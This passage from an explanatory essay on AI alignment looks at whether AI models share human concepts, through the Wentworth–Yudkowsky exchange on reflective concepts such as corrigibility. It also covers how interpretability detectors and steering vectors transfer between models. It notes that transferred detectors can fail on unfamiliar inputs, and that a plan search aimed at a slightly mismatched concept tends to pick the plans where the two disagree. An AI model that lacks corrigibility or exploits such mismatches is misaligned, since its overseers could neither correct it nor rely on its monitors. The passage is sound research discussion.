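Some compressed descriptions form a continuum. Suppose a program has to reproduce a photograph using only 100 colours. The best palette changes slightly if one measures the errors differently or uses a faster but less exact method to choose it, so no single palette is the natural one. Concepts such as "tree" might vary in the same way, or they might be discrete, like the letters of an alphabet. This is an empirical question, and experiments that report only an average similarity can't answer it.

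One can also treat naturalness as a matter of degree. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes that a concept is more natural the more that algorithms able to learn our universe efficiently favour it. On this view, a failure with one algorithm slightly lowers the estimated naturalness of the concepts involved, which seems a sensible way to treat word vectors. But then no single result could refute the hypothesis. Harwood's post reports a similar suggestion by Alex Altair, that small changes in goals should change a system's abstractions only slightly. That would be a testable prediction, but someone would first have to define how to measure changes in goals and in abstractions.

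### Predictive and reflective concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth argues that natural abstraction is behind most of the disagreements that he knows of with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right about it. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that whether natural abstraction holds depends on the kind of concept.

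He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons matter to anyone who predicts the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, since an AI can do different things from a person, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which people use to describe how much effort something takes them. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and might instead classify problems by which of its own methods work on them.

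Yudkowsky thinks human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) are heavily reflective. If he is right, an AI could share all our concepts in physics and chemistry and still lack the ones we most want it to have.

Wentworth agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" the way people do, but he thinks the concept could still be a natural one for predicting humans. The AI would then have the concept as part of its knowledge about people, and one could use it there without expecting the AI to care about it. He also doubts that corrigibility is essentially reflective. It may be possible to describe it by what a system does rather than how it thinks about itself. He would first use a powerful AI for science and engineering, which require few reflective concepts.

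Other commenters made a similar point about values. Representing both what people want and what they say they want helps a system predict human behaviour, because both affect what people do. But people disagree about what they want and how to extend it to new situations. A system could represent all of this disagreement accurately and still contain no single concept of human values to point to.

The alignment experiments hardly bear on this dispute. Their test items are common words, everyday photographs, galaxies and molecules. Yudkowsky's concern is about reflective concepts, so even a perfect match on all of these items wouldn't answer it, and a failure to match Finnish nouns doesn't support it. Two language models might represent the word "kindness" similarly because both have learned how people use it, but that wouldn't show which concepts either model relies on when it evaluates its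 own plans.

### What alignment and interpretability need

The most important practical question for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is whether human concepts can be found inside a model. Wentworth mentions one possible use for such concepts, called retargeting the search. If researchers could locate both the part of a model that searches for plans and the model's version of a human concept, they might be able to direct the search toward that concept.

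Researchers can find a concept in a single model by collecting examples and counterexamples, recording the model's internal activity, and fitting a simple classifier. This does not require a second model with the same geometry, and because people supply the labels, the failures of unsupervised matching hardly matter here. The method works only if the model has the information that distinguishes the examples, in a form the classifier can read. Where it applies, the natural-latents theorem guarantees that the information is present, but not that a simple classifier can read it, because one learner's latent may be a very complicated function of another's.

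Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, would also be more efficient if a finding in one model carried over to others. Suppose researchers have found a detector for some concept in model A, a direction w such that w · x is high when the concept is present. Suppose also that an invertible linear map M turns A's embeddings into those of model B, so that y = Mx. Then

$$w\cdot x=(M^{-\top}w)\cdot y,$$

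so the right detector for B is $M^{-\top}w$. Researchers may also want to move a steering vector v, which they add to x in order to strengthen the concept. In B it becomes Mv.

The two rules are the same for a rotation but can differ a lot for other linear maps. If M triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the detector (1, 1) becomes (1/3, 1), while the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), so the two now point 53 degrees apart. A linear map is therefore enough to transfer a finding, as long as one uses the right rule for each purpose, but a map that is nearly a rotation makes mistakes less likely. Shared neighbourhoods alone don't provide a map, so they give no way to transfer either kind of vector.

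| Hope | Sameness it requires | Bearing of failed word matching |
|---|---|---|
| People can find a human concept in a model from labelled examples | The model has the information in readable form | Very little |
| A detector or steering vector carries over to another model | A linear map, which known pairs may help to fit | Some, if even the fitted map is poor |
| One rule carries over both | Nearly a rotation | Some, if the best rotation is poor |
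| Researchers can connect two models without known pairs | Similar distances and no near-symmetries | Direct |
| An AI's own reflective concepts match ours | The same boundaries for values and corrigibility | None |

In the two middle cases, where a poor fit would matter, the evidence from recent text encoders is more encouraging than that from word vectors. Dar connected five of these encoders with maps that were almost rotations, but tested the maps on text from the same source used to fit them.

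Even when a map between two models' representations exists, it can fail on dissimilar data. Jha and colleagues' translators often failed on medical records, even between some encoders whose embeddings had matched before translation. If a safety researcher transferred a detector through such a map, the detector could stop working on unfamiliar inputs, where detectors may matter most.

A model's version of a human concept must match ours more closely when it is used as a target than when it is used in a detector. Suppose the two versions agree on 99.9% of possible plans. In a search over a million plans, they will disagree about roughly a thousand, and a search that selects plans scoring well on the model's version may well choose one of those.
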